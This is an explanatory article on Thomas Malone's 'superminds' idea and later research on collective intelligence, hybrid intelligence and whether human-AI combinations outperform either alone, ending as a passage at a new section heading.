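# Thomas Malone's superminds idea in research on human-AI collaboration

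## What Malone means by superminds

"Supermind" is Thomas W. Malone's word for a group of individuals, human or machine, whose joint behaviour looks intelligent. Malone is a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founding director of its Center for Collective Intelligence, according to his MIT Sloan faculty page, *Thomas W. Malone*. The center studies how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before. He explained the idea of superminds at length in *Superminds* (2018), a book for general readers, and in 2024 he helped test part of it by co-writing a review of experiments on people working with AI.

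### The definition and its reach

Malone defines a supermind as "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent", a definition that the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Supermind Design Primer* (2021) quotes from page 20 of his book. The primer's examples are companies, governments, labour markets, scientific communities, the editors of Wikipedia and the whole US economy, which all act intelligently "at least sometimes".

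Both halves of the definition are loose. On the web page for their *Handbook of Collective Intelligence*, Malone and Bernstein count people, computational agents and organisations as possible members of a group, so a supermind can contain other superminds. They call a group's behaviour intelligent if it shows, for example, perception, learning, judgment or problem solving. Malone told two Deloitte consultants, Guszcza and Schwartz (2019), in *Superminds*, that a group with no human members would also qualify, whether it consisted of computers, bees, ants or even bacteria.

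For years Malone defined "collective intelligence" in almost the same words as "supermind". In the 2019 interview he separated the two terms, using "supermind" for the group and "collective intelligence" for a property of that group.

In *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2018), Malone argues that groups produced virtually every human achievement, from written language to the turkey sandwich. Even Einstein relied heavily on earlier work by others.

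### Five kinds of group and five mental processes

Malone sorts superminds by how they make decisions. The definitions in the table follow the primer and *Supermind Ideator* (Rick, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2023), which Malone co-wrote. The examples of what computers change come from his March 2024 interview in Asian Management Insights, *Superminds at Work*.

| Kind | How the group decides | What computers change |
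|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Members delegate decisions to individuals with different levels of authority | Algorithms make the operational decisions behind each Google search, while people manage, train and maintain them |
| Democracy | Members vote | In a "liquid democracy", people vote on the issues they care about and hand their other votes to human or computer proxies |
| Market | Buyers and sellers make agreements in pairs, and the sum of these is the group's decision | Programs trade in financial markets alongside people |
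| Community | Members reach an informal consensus based on shared norms and reputations | People and bots edit the same Wikipedia articles |
| Ecosystem | Whoever has the most power prevails, and the fittest survive | Computers shift the balance of power between companies, governments and other superminds |

An ecosystem operates by what Malone calls the law of the jungle, whereas members of the other four types of supermind cooperate to some degree. He also uses "ecosystem" for relations between superminds, as when countries compete in trade or war.

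Most organisations combine several kinds of supermind. In a podcast interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances, recorded after the release of ChatGPT, Malone described a company as a hierarchy that also contains a labour market and a set of communities, which can conflict with each other. For example, a change ordered by managers can stall because the community of employees would rather not make it.

In the same interview he explained that hierarchies are so common because they need less communication. Problems go up a few links and directions come back down. A democracy brings more knowledge to bear on a question, but every member has to learn what the question is and express an opinion, and someone has to count the votes. That is slow and expensive, which is why most governments hold votes only every few years. Computers make the process cheaper. On this account, a new technology can change which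 kind of group is practical even without taking over any task from a person.

The second list describes five processes a group needs to act intelligently. According to the primer, a group must *decide* what to do before acting, and for that it must *create* some options. It decides and creates better if it can *sense* the world and *remember* the past. Over time it can *learn* to do all of this better. Malone holds that any intelligent system needs these five processes, whether it is a person, a computer or a group.

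Wikipedia shows how the two lists work together. Its editors are mainly a community. *The Collective Intelligence Genome*, which Malone co-wrote earlier for MIT Sloan Management Review, describes Wikipedia as having almost no central control, with nearly anyone able to change nearly anything and a loose consensus determining which changes stay. Wikipedia is also partly a hierarchy, since administrators can block users and delete pages, and partly a democracy, since editors elect an arbitration committee. As for the processes, editors create when they draft an article, decide when they keep, change or undo someone else's draft, and sense when they notice a news event or find a published source. They remember through each article's saved history and learn by rewriting their guidelines after disputes.

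Computers contribute to the group in two ways. Some act as members, such as a bot that does a little of the sensing and deciding when it spots vandalism and reverses it. Their larger effect is to connect thousands of strangers so that they can reach an informal consensus, which they could hardly have done by mail. Malone calls this hyperconnectivity, meaning the connection of people to other people, and often to computers, on a scale and in ways that were impossible before. He said in 2019 that people tend to overestimate the potential of AI and underestimate that of hyperconnectivity, because intelligent machines are easy to imagine but hard to build, while massively connected groups are easier to build than to imagine.

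### Does so broad a definition explain anything?

The term "supermind" may explain little about any human group because it covers nearly all of them. Malone says that almost all known human groups belong to one of his five categories. The ecosystem category includes groups whose members simply fight for power, so it is hard to think of a group that the scheme leaves out. The word "seem" in his definition adds to the problem because it lets the observer decide whether a group qualifies.

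*Key defining concepts* (Boucher, Hallin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field's vocabulary, calls the definition of collective intelligence in Malone and Bernstein's handbook "stripped-down". Some of the other definitions in the survey set a standard that a group can fail to meet. Hiltz and Turoff, writing about computer conferencing in 1978, required a group to decide at least as well as any single member, and Geoff Mulgan's 2017 definition requires good decisions. Malone's definition has neither requirement, though loose definitions are common. Baltzersen (2022), in *What Is Collective Intelligence?*, finds most definitions of the term vague and inconsistent across disciplines.

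Malone's best reply would be that he means the typology for people who design groups. He and colleagues at his centre turned it into a method called Supermind Design, which the primer describes as a way of generating lots of ideas in the hope of finding a few good ones. The method consists of "moves", which are questions to ask about a problem. Three are common to many design methods: Zoom Out (what is this a part or a type of?), Zoom In (what are its parts or types?) and Analogize. The other three come from Malone's framework. The designer considers which of the five kinds of group could do the job (Groupify), which of the five processes the job needs (Cognify) and how technology could help (Technify).

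The primer's worked example comes from a project on depression in Japan:

- The designers start with how a doctor can diagnose depression.
- Groupify turns the doctor into a doctor's office, and zooming out twice turns the office into a healthcare system and then a whole society.
- Zooming in from society leads to communities, and Technify turns those into online social networks.
- Cognify narrows diagnosing to sensing.
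- A last Technify yields the idea of using machine learning to pick up signs of depression in the way people communicate online.

Breadth is an advantage for this purpose, because a checklist that left out markets would never prompt anyone to try one. Malone treats public problems the same way. In 2019 he suggested that fake news could be left to markets (which had not worked well so far), regulated by government hierarchies, or handled by communities, with respected organisations rating the credibility of news sources.

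It is less clear how well the method works. Rick and colleagues built Supermind Ideator, a program that applies the moves automatically using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model. They tuned the model on about 1,600 cases of real organisational practice. They then tried the program with 40 professionals, mostly with ten to twenty years' experience or more, in online sessions of about 45 minutes. Each participant brought a problem and thought aloud about the program's suggestions. Reactions were generally positive, but the researchers collected opinions about the tool and its likely uses, and nobody checked whether a group designed this way went on to perform better.

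The objection is fair against the word "supermind", whose definition predicts nothing by itself. It is weaker against the five kinds of supermind, because some claims about them could turn out to be false. One is that hierarchies are common because they save on communication, and should become less common as communication gets cheaper. Malone and his colleagues have also tried to measure a group's intelligence with a single statistical factor that predicts its performance across varied tasks.

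### From humans in the loop to computers in the group

Malone would start with the human groups that already do most things and add computers where they help. His slogan for this is "computers in the group", in contrast to "humans in the loop", a phrase often used in discussions of AI at work. He thinks that phrase usually means that computers will do almost everything, with a few people around in case something goes wrong.

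Malone names four roles that a computer can play in a supermind, in rising order of independence. A *tool*, such as a spreadsheet, does what its user tells it and needs almost constant attention. An *assistant* takes some initiative. Guszcza's example is insurance software that settles simple claims alone and leaves complicated ones to a person. A *peer* does the same kind of work as the human members. One of Malone's favourite examples is his own research with Yiftach Nagar, in which they trained algorithms to predict the next play in American football games and let them take part alongside people in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell stakes in possible outcomes. A *manager* assigns or evaluates other members' work. Malone points out that people already let traffic lights direct them and don't mind. Another of his examples is Foldit, a system in which people propose new ways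 to fold protein molecules and computers score them.

Malone borrows from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, to explain how such a mixed group could form one intelligence. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, a 1980s book, Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. Each is mindless by itself, and intelligence comes from joining them in the right ways. In an excerpt from *Superminds*, Malone sees a hint of this in Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with thousands of agents. One question was which president had given full US recognition to Communist China. Some agents proposed the names of presidents, while others searched reference works and proposed further names. Many agents then weighed different kinds of evidence and "voted" for the answers they rated most plausible, and the winning answer was Jimmy Carter.

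Malone thinks general AI, whenever it comes, will very likely combine many specialised forms of reasoning that together produce general intelligence. It would then itself be an example of collective intelligence. He argues that people can already build societies of mind in which some of the agents are human. Those human agents may not always know, or care, whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

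*Examining the Society of Mind*, a commentary on Minsky's theory, warns against likening his societies to human communities, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are highly specialised. This weakens the analogy with Malone's mixed groups, whose human members already have the general intelligence that, in Minsky's scheme, arises from how the agents are arranged.

### The argument in four premises

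Malone defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He distinguishes specialised intelligence, which works only for particular goals in particular settings, from general intelligence, which works for many different goals across many settings. He observed in 2019 that Watson could beat the best human players at *Jeopardy!* but could not play tic-tac-toe. His argument for including computers in the group has four premises.

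1. **Human-level AI is probably many decades away.** Malone said this in May 2018 to Baskin, in *In ‘Superminds,’ an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs*, adding that any normal five-year-old had more general intelligence than the most advanced computers. In January 2019 he told Guszcza and Schwartz that machines able to do everything people do, better and cheaper, were "probably at least many decades away".
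2. **Until then, people supply the general intelligence that machines lack.** This is from the 2018 book. Machines contribute knowledge and specialised capabilities, and people contribute general intelligence along with specialised skills of their own.
3. **Well-connected groups of people and computers can therefore outdo either alone.** The book again, in 2018: when connected "in the right ways", such groups can often get closer to perfect intelligence than people or computers could by themselves.
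4. **People will still set the goals and judge the results.** Malone told Asian Management Insights in March 2024 that, however much computers can accomplish, "we will probably still want humans" to set goals for them and to judge the results by human values.

Some of the premises could hold even if others fail. The case for mixed groups assumes that machines lack something people have, so it depends on how long that remains true. Hyperconnectivity gives the case some separate support, because linking people to one another could make a group smarter however capable AI is. The premise about goals is a prediction about what people will want, so it does not depend on any forecast of what machines will be able to do.

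## How researchers extended group intelligence to teams with AI

Malone's definition of a supermind lets an observer decide whether a group seems intelligent. In 2010 he and four colleagues, led by Anita Williams Woolley, a professor of organisational behaviour at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to replace that judgment with a test score. Woolley and Malone have continued to write papers together, and she and other colleagues have extended the idea to teams that include AI.

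### A test score for groups

Intelligence testing rests on a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman documented in 1904. People who score well on one kind of mental test usually score well on other kinds too. Psychologists summarise this pattern with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. In individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation, and psychologists call it general intelligence, or *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for an equivalent in groups, which they called *c*.

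The researchers tested 699 people in two studies. The first had 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. Each member took an individual intelligence test, and then the groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Each group then played checkers against a standardised computer opponent. The researchers left the checkers result out of *c* so that they could test whether *c* predicted performance on a new task.

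Scores on the tasks had an average correlation of .28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the next for 18%. The researchers gave each group a *c* score, weighting each task by how closely it tracked the first factor. This score had a correlation of .52 with success at checkers. The correlation was .18 for the members' average intelligence and .13 for the intelligence of the cleverest member, and the researchers could not distinguish either from chance.

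The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and an architectural design problem as the final task. The first factor again accounted for 44% of the variation. The researchers also gave the design problem to 63 people working alone, and individual intelligence predicted their results (.33). For the groups, *c* predicted the results, but the members' average intelligence did not.

Three features of a group went with a higher *c*:

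- **Social perceptiveness.** The members' average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes correlated with *c* at .26.
- **Evenly shared conversation.** Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (–.41). Only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded who was speaking.
- **The share of women.** The correlation was .23, and most of it ran through social perceptiveness, on which women in the sample scored higher than men.

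Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. If *c* is real, changing how a group's members interact may make the group more intelligent, which is what Malone hopes computers will do.

### The dispute over *c*

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and judged the support for *c* generally weak. The general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also thought two statistical artifacts might have inflated the correlations between tasks. One was low effort, because a group that doesn't try will do badly at everything, which makes its scores on unrelated tasks correlate. The other was the nested structure of the data, in which people belong to groups and bring their own abilities to every task. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017),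 Credé argued that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect a team, so one general factor cannot predict its performance.

Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misread the evidence on individual tasks, and that the data did not support treating members' effort and abilities as artifacts. They agreed that the measures needed improving. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Malone and Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, *c*, that predicted performance on further tasks. How a group worked together predicted *c* better than the members' individual skill or the make-up of the group did.

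Their involvement matters because a review published the same year found that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce *c* succeeded, while every independent attempt partly or wholly failed. The review, *g versus c*, by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), three researchers at Australian universities, covered 19 samples, seven of them from researchers unconnected with Woolley. The independent samples were small, at 26 to 86 groups each, so bad luck could explain some of the failures, but it is less likely to explain all of them.

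Rowe and his co-authors also estimated an average correlation of .26 between *c* and performance on separate tasks, half the figure for checkers in 2010. A correlation of .26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Earlier meta-analyses had found almost the same correlation, .28, between group performance and the members' average intelligence. But in the few *c* studies that measured both, average intelligence barely predicted group performance (.06).

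The three correlates are less well established than *c* itself. *High-performing teams*, a later study, found no significant relation between collective intelligence and any of them, though groups with more conscientious members did somewhat better. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also cites research suggesting that many people score close to the maximum on the eye-reading test, which makes it hard to distinguish between them.

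Some general factor probably exists in small groups doing short test-like tasks, but its size and causes are uncertain. None of these studies establishes that a group that includes a machine would also have one.

### Memory, attention and reasoning in mixed teams

A *c* score measures how well a group performs but doesn't explain why. Pranav Gupta and Woolley proposed an explanation that could apply to machines as well as people. In *Articulating the role of artificial intelligence in collective intelligence*, they argue that memory, attention and reasoning are fundamental to intelligence in any system. In a group, each of these depends on "transactive" processes, meaning exchanges between members. Gupta developed the theory further in *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence* (2022).

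A hospital ward can illustrate the three systems and what AI might add to each:

- **Memory.** Members divide up what there is to know and keep track of who knows what. An AI system could search records that nobody has time to read, or direct a question to the nurse who has seen the problem before.
- **Attention.** Members coordinate what each of them is working on and when. An AI system could detect that two doctors are chasing the same test result while nobody is watching a patient who is getting worse.
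- **Reasoning.** Members bring their different goals into line and choose which to pursue. An AI system could flag that the surgeon and the physiotherapist are planning for different outcomes, and set out the options for them.

These overlap with Malone's list of mental processes, which also includes remembering and deciding. Gupta and Woolley give more weight than Malone does to how members stay coordinated as their work changes. *Understanding Collective Intelligence*, an overview of the theory, therefore defines collective intelligence as the ability to solve a wide range of problems over time, in complex and changing conditions.

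The three systems have some statistical support. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed data from 22 studies, with the same numbers of people and groups as the 2021 analysis. A hierarchical model with three factors, matching memory, attention and reasoning, fitted better than the plausible alternatives, especially in established groups, which had had time to develop habits of working together. This evidence is about how groups of people think, and it does not show whether AI would strengthen any of the three systems.

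In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) built a network of software agents that estimate what each teammate believes from the messages the teammates exchange. The agents revise these estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new evidence. Westby and Riedl showed that such an agent could, in principle, generate interventions that would raise a team's collective intelligence above what the people would achieve alone. In a working team, however, members may ignore the agent's advice.

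In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), including Woolley, call for a field of research on such teams, which they name COHUMAIN, for Collective Human-Machine Intelligence. They ask how anyone can know that a system of people and machines is collectively intelligent as a whole, when technology improves individual abilities in so many ways. They argue that social scientists underestimate technology in their models and that technologists overestimate it. They propose combining the transactive systems model with instance-based learning theory, which explains decisions as drawing on memories of similar past situations. Engineers could use the transactive systems model to work out what a team needs from AI agents, and instance-based learning theory to design agents that collaborate with people.

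In 2026 Woolley and others turned this work into design advice. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, their paper recommends that organisations define goals, divide roles, direct attention, build shared stores of knowledge and keep training and evaluating the team. In Woolley's division of labour, AI helps people notice, remember and reason through more, while people supply context, judgment and accountability.

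### Does reading other minds help people work with AI?

Social perceptiveness was one of the correlates of *c*, so people who understand others well may also work well with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using data on 667 people who had solved reasoning problems with and without AI. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Riedl and Weidmann extended it to estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

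Solving problems well alone and solving them well with AI turned out to be distinct abilities. People who were better at "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others know and think, did better with AI but no better alone. Even moment-to-moment changes in how much someone took the AI's perspective affected the quality of the AI's responses. According to Riedl and Weidmann's summary page, help from GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and help from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. The best problem-solvers still did best overall, but less able people gained the most.

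Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy. But they measure them against people working alone, so the gains are evidence of human augmentation and don't show whether the pair outperformed the AI alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) warns that such before-and-after comparisons cannot show whether a person and a machine combined their strengths or the machine simply did the work.

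The same paper nevertheless finds that people in this study did more than copy the AI's answers. Those who gained most on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain most on questions it could not solve, with a correlation of .80. If people had merely handed their questions to the AI, they should have gained only on the questions it could solve. At a theory-of-mind score of zero, access to AI brought no detectable benefit, though that estimate was very uncertain.

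The result links research on human groups to work with AI, but it is a correlation. An experiment that trained some people to take the AI's perspective would better test whether the skill itself produces the gains.

### Hybrid intelligence

Researchers in information systems and computer science started from the pairing of person and machine, while Woolley's colleagues extended a theory of groups. In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) define the term as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence. The combination must reach better results than either could separately, and the two must keep improving by learning from each other.

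Their main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned from human experts' moves and later beat world-class players. It also played moves those players could not have imagined, and professionals then changed how they played. The example fits the second condition better than the first, since AlphaGo won its games without a human partner.

Dellermann and his co-authors quote the definition of collective intelligence from Malone and Bernstein's handbook and share Malone's belief that people and machines have complementary strengths. But they reserve "collective intelligence" for large groups of similar members, such as crowds of people or schools of fish, and use "hybrid intelligence" for combinations of unlike members. This narrows Malone's idea considerably, because the handbook counts computational agents as possible members. Their usage also doesn't fit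 Woolley's study, which they cite in support, because her groups had two to five people.

Malone predicts that well-connected people and computers will often outperform either alone. Dellermann and his co-authors make this superior performance part of their definition of hybrid intelligence. This is the more useful departure from Malone, because researchers can test by experiment whether a pairing qualifies.

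Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, also require the combination of people and machines to achieve goals that neither could reach alone. They add that the machine should augment human intellect instead of replacing it. Their definition doesn't include learning, which appears instead among the four challenges they set for the field: making hybrid systems collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable.

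Both groups based their arguments on the limits of the AI they knew. Akata and her co-authors wrote that it fell short on common sense, general knowledge and collaboration. Dellermann and his co-authors expected hybrid intelligence to be the most likely division of labour for the coming decades, because the road to artificial general intelligence was "still a long one". Malone's first premise is also that artificial general intelligence is far off, so advances in AI could overtake both his idea and hybrid intelligence.

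### A doctor who overrules the model

Dellermann and his co-authors give the example of a doctor who receives an AI system's predictions from CT scans and chooses among them using intuition and empathy. They do not ask what happens if the system diagnoses better than the doctor.

Suppose a model and a doctor each have to decide whether 1,000 patients have a certain disease. The model alone would diagnose 900 correctly and the doctor alone 800. The doctor sees the model's answers and overrules 60 of them. Because the diagnosis is yes or no, each change either corrects an error or introduces one. If 40 are corrections and 20 are new errors, the pair gets 920 patients right and beats the model. If 20 are corrections and 40 are new errors, the pair gets 880 right, which is much better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone.

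| Notion | 880 right | 920 right |
|---|---|---|
| Supermind (Malone) | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid intelligence (Dellermann and colleagues) | No | Only if doctor and model also learn from each other |
| Hybrid intelligence (Akata and colleagues) | No | Yes, provided the model augments the doctor |
| Collective intelligence as *c* | Unknown, as this is only one task | Unknown, for the same reason |

The doctor and the model count as a supermind whether or not the doctor can overrule the model, because they act together in a way that seems intelligent. The term therefore doesn't help the hospital decide whether to let doctors overrule the model.

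*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that a rule for combining human and machine judgments generally cannot produce synergy if it considers only their overall accuracy. Synergy depends on whether they correct each other's errors case by case. A doctor who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve on its results by knowing when to overrule it. In what psychologists call a "broken-leg" case, a formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. A doctor may likewise know something about a patient that is missing from the scan. A hospital could test whether doctors know when to overrule the model by recording both answers before the doctor sees the model's, and then comparing every overruling with the eventual diagnosis.

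Those records would also help with the learning condition. Doctors cannot learn which of their decisions to overrule the AI were mistakes unless they find out how their patients fared. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found that explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people also received feedback on outcomes, and with negative synergy when they did not. The authors call the finding that feedback helps on its own tentative. The model would have to learn too, for instance by being retrained on the cases in which the doctor was right. A model that stays fixed after installation does not meet the definition, however well the pair performs.

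Evidence that a doctor and an AI model have an ability as a team has to come from how they use each other's contributions. If the hospital installed a more accurate model and the doctor accepted every answer, the team's score would rise only because the model had improved, which would not show a team-level ability. Evidence of *c*, the general collective intelligence factor, would also require good results across many kinds of task.

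### Tool or teammate?

Some researchers object to treating the model as half of a pair, as the example does. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, reverses Malone's slogan by putting people in the group and computers in the loop. He wants designers to build powerful tools that people control. He thinks "teammate" is the wrong word for a machine because a machine cannot bear responsibility for what it does.

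Akata and her co-authors want to promote machines "from tools to partners". Unlike a tool, a partner needs abilities such as modeling what its colleagues believe, understanding joint action and grasping social norms like reciprocity. Yet in the same article they recommend viewing AI systems as "cognitive prostheses", which are tools that help people think and act better. In *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence*, Riedl, De Cremer and colleagues also allow for both roles, with AI either contributing to a solution directly or serving as a tool and mentor that helps people coordinate.

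The dispute is partly about words. Malone counts "tool" as one of the roles a computer can play inside a supermind, so calling something a tool does not exclude it from the group. The two sides are also closer on responsibility than their slogans suggest, since Woolley too assigns accountability to people. They differ mainly over design. A designer who wants a teammate will try to make the machine take initiative and model its colleagues' beliefs, while one who follows Shneiderman will focus on giving people control. Riedl and Weidmann's finding that perspective-taking helps is compatible with both approaches, because a skilled user of a tool also needs to know what it can and cannot do.

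Published research is a poor guide to which approach works better, because researchers use "team" for very different arrangements. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read in full 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work. Of the 27 that studied one person with an AI system, 14 used the language of teams or collaboration, as did 20 of the 23 that studied several people working as peers. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output. They contrast an endoscopist who reviews videos of lesions with AI support with a simulated intensive-care team that coordinates with an AI agent. The first is evidence about how one doctor takes advice, and only the second bears directly on how a group of clinicians works together. Most of Malone's superminds are groups of people, so experiments on one person and one machine test only a small part of his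 idea.

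## Whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two

Malone's third premise is that well-connected people and computers can outperform either alone. Malone, Michelle Vaccaro and Abdullah Almaatouq produced the largest tests of this premise so far. On average, the combinations they reviewed performed worse than the people or the computers alone, whichever was better.

### Two different comparisons

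A person working with an AI system can outperform a person working alone but still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore distinguishes human augmentation, in which the combination outperforms the human alone, from human-AI synergy, in which it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone.

Their examples come from a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

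| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Both together | Gain over human | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | –4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Both tasks show augmentation, but only the bird task shows synergy. The AI caught fake reviews better by itself than with people. Researchers who hadn't measured the AI alone would have missed this and reported a gain of 14 points over people alone.

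An early draft of the study called augmentation "weak synergy". According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objected that synergy should benefit both parties, whereas a strong AI gains nothing by helping a weaker person. The referee added that Google and Photoshop also help people in this way. The authors changed the name, but they still consider augmentation the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving a task to AI alone.

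### The first large test

Vaccaro, then a doctoral student at MIT, conceived the 2024 study, collected the data and ran the statistics. Malone and Almaatouq, an assistant professor at MIT Sloan who had studied synergy in human groups, gave feedback, and all three wrote the paper. The study covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

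Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Augmentation averaged 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. Synergy averaged –0.23 (–0.39 to –0.07), so on average the combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Malone called this "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Most combinations scored between the two, since they beat the weaker one by an average of 1.14.

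Synergy varied with the type of task and with who was better alone:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | –0.27 | –0.44 to –0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | –0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | –0.54 | –0.71 to –0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose among options or give a number, while a creation task has an open-ended answer. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference in results between the two types of task was statistically significant.

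In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This would explain why people improved on the AI's bird identifications but made some of its verdicts on hotel reviews worse, though they did not test this explanation. For creation tasks, they suggest that a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine detail. In their 2023 paper on Supermind Ideator, Rick and colleagues add that creative work may also suit collaboration because people can easily discard a poor suggestion, and even an irrelevant one may prompt a useful idea.

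The average doesn't reliably predict how a particular system will perform, because almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) favoured the combination over its better member. Some of these results will be due to chance, but *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) still goes too far in citing the study as evidence that true synergy is rare.

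The study has other gaps. It mostly covered AI from before generative models, such as image classifiers, and in 65 of the 370 comparisons the researchers only simulated an AI. It also left out tasks that one party cannot do alone. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Generative AI and Collective Intelligence* describes a 2022 case in which 50 people who could not program used GPT-3 to write software about as well as programmers did, and more cheaply. The GPT-3 experiments were in the first draft of the 2024 paper, but the authors cut them after a referee found one unconvincing.

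Another referee argued that the main reason to keep people involved in high-stakes decisions, such as bail and radiology, is to catch rare but disastrous errors, which average performance doesn't capture. The authors agreed that this could justify including people even where AI is more accurate and cheaper on average, and proposed measures that weight each error by the harm it causes. Their averages don't weight errors this way, so they are weak evidence for removing people from such decisions.

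### An automated review of generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI alone. AI agents did most of the work:

1. The researchers assembled 1,759 records from two databases and from twelve earlier reviews.
2. An agent followed citations to and from every paper that qualified, which brought the total to 15,495 records.
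3. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers.
4. A reviewing agent looked for the full texts and accepted 420 papers.
5. An extracting agent recorded the scores, the number of participants and features of each experiment, producing 1,955 effect sizes.

These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, and an auditing agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The process repeats on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new papers appear.

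Augmentation averaged 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Synergy averaged –0.35 (–0.52 to –0.18), but this figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments. The 2024 review included only papers that reported how the AI performed alone. The new review dropped that requirement, and fewer than one in ten of its effect sizes can be used to measure synergy.

The synergy figure is lower than in 2024, but this does not show that collaboration has got worse, because the two confidence intervals overlap and the new figure rises to –0.20 without eight outlying experiments. But the shortfall has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, so the older AI in the first set cannot be the whole explanation.

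Both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 study had only three experiments of this kind, and they show what dividing the work can involve:

- **Assessing patients.** Physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on the features it used, and the system then made the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
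- **Classifying images.** An AI model classified the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person, and passed on the rest. The combination reached 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- **Summarising posts.** People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's drafts (4.7) but worse than summaries people wrote themselves (5.8).

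Dividing the work helps only if each part goes to the person or AI that does it better. The link in the 2026 data is also weak evidence of cause and effect. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways from those that are not. The researchers treat these results as hypotheses for new experiments.

The pipeline is also open to doubt. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. The auditing agent, using its own samples of 30, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But two AI models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish accuracy. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review is slow, so many of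 the experiments will have used models well behind the current ones.

### Did the participants have a fair chance?

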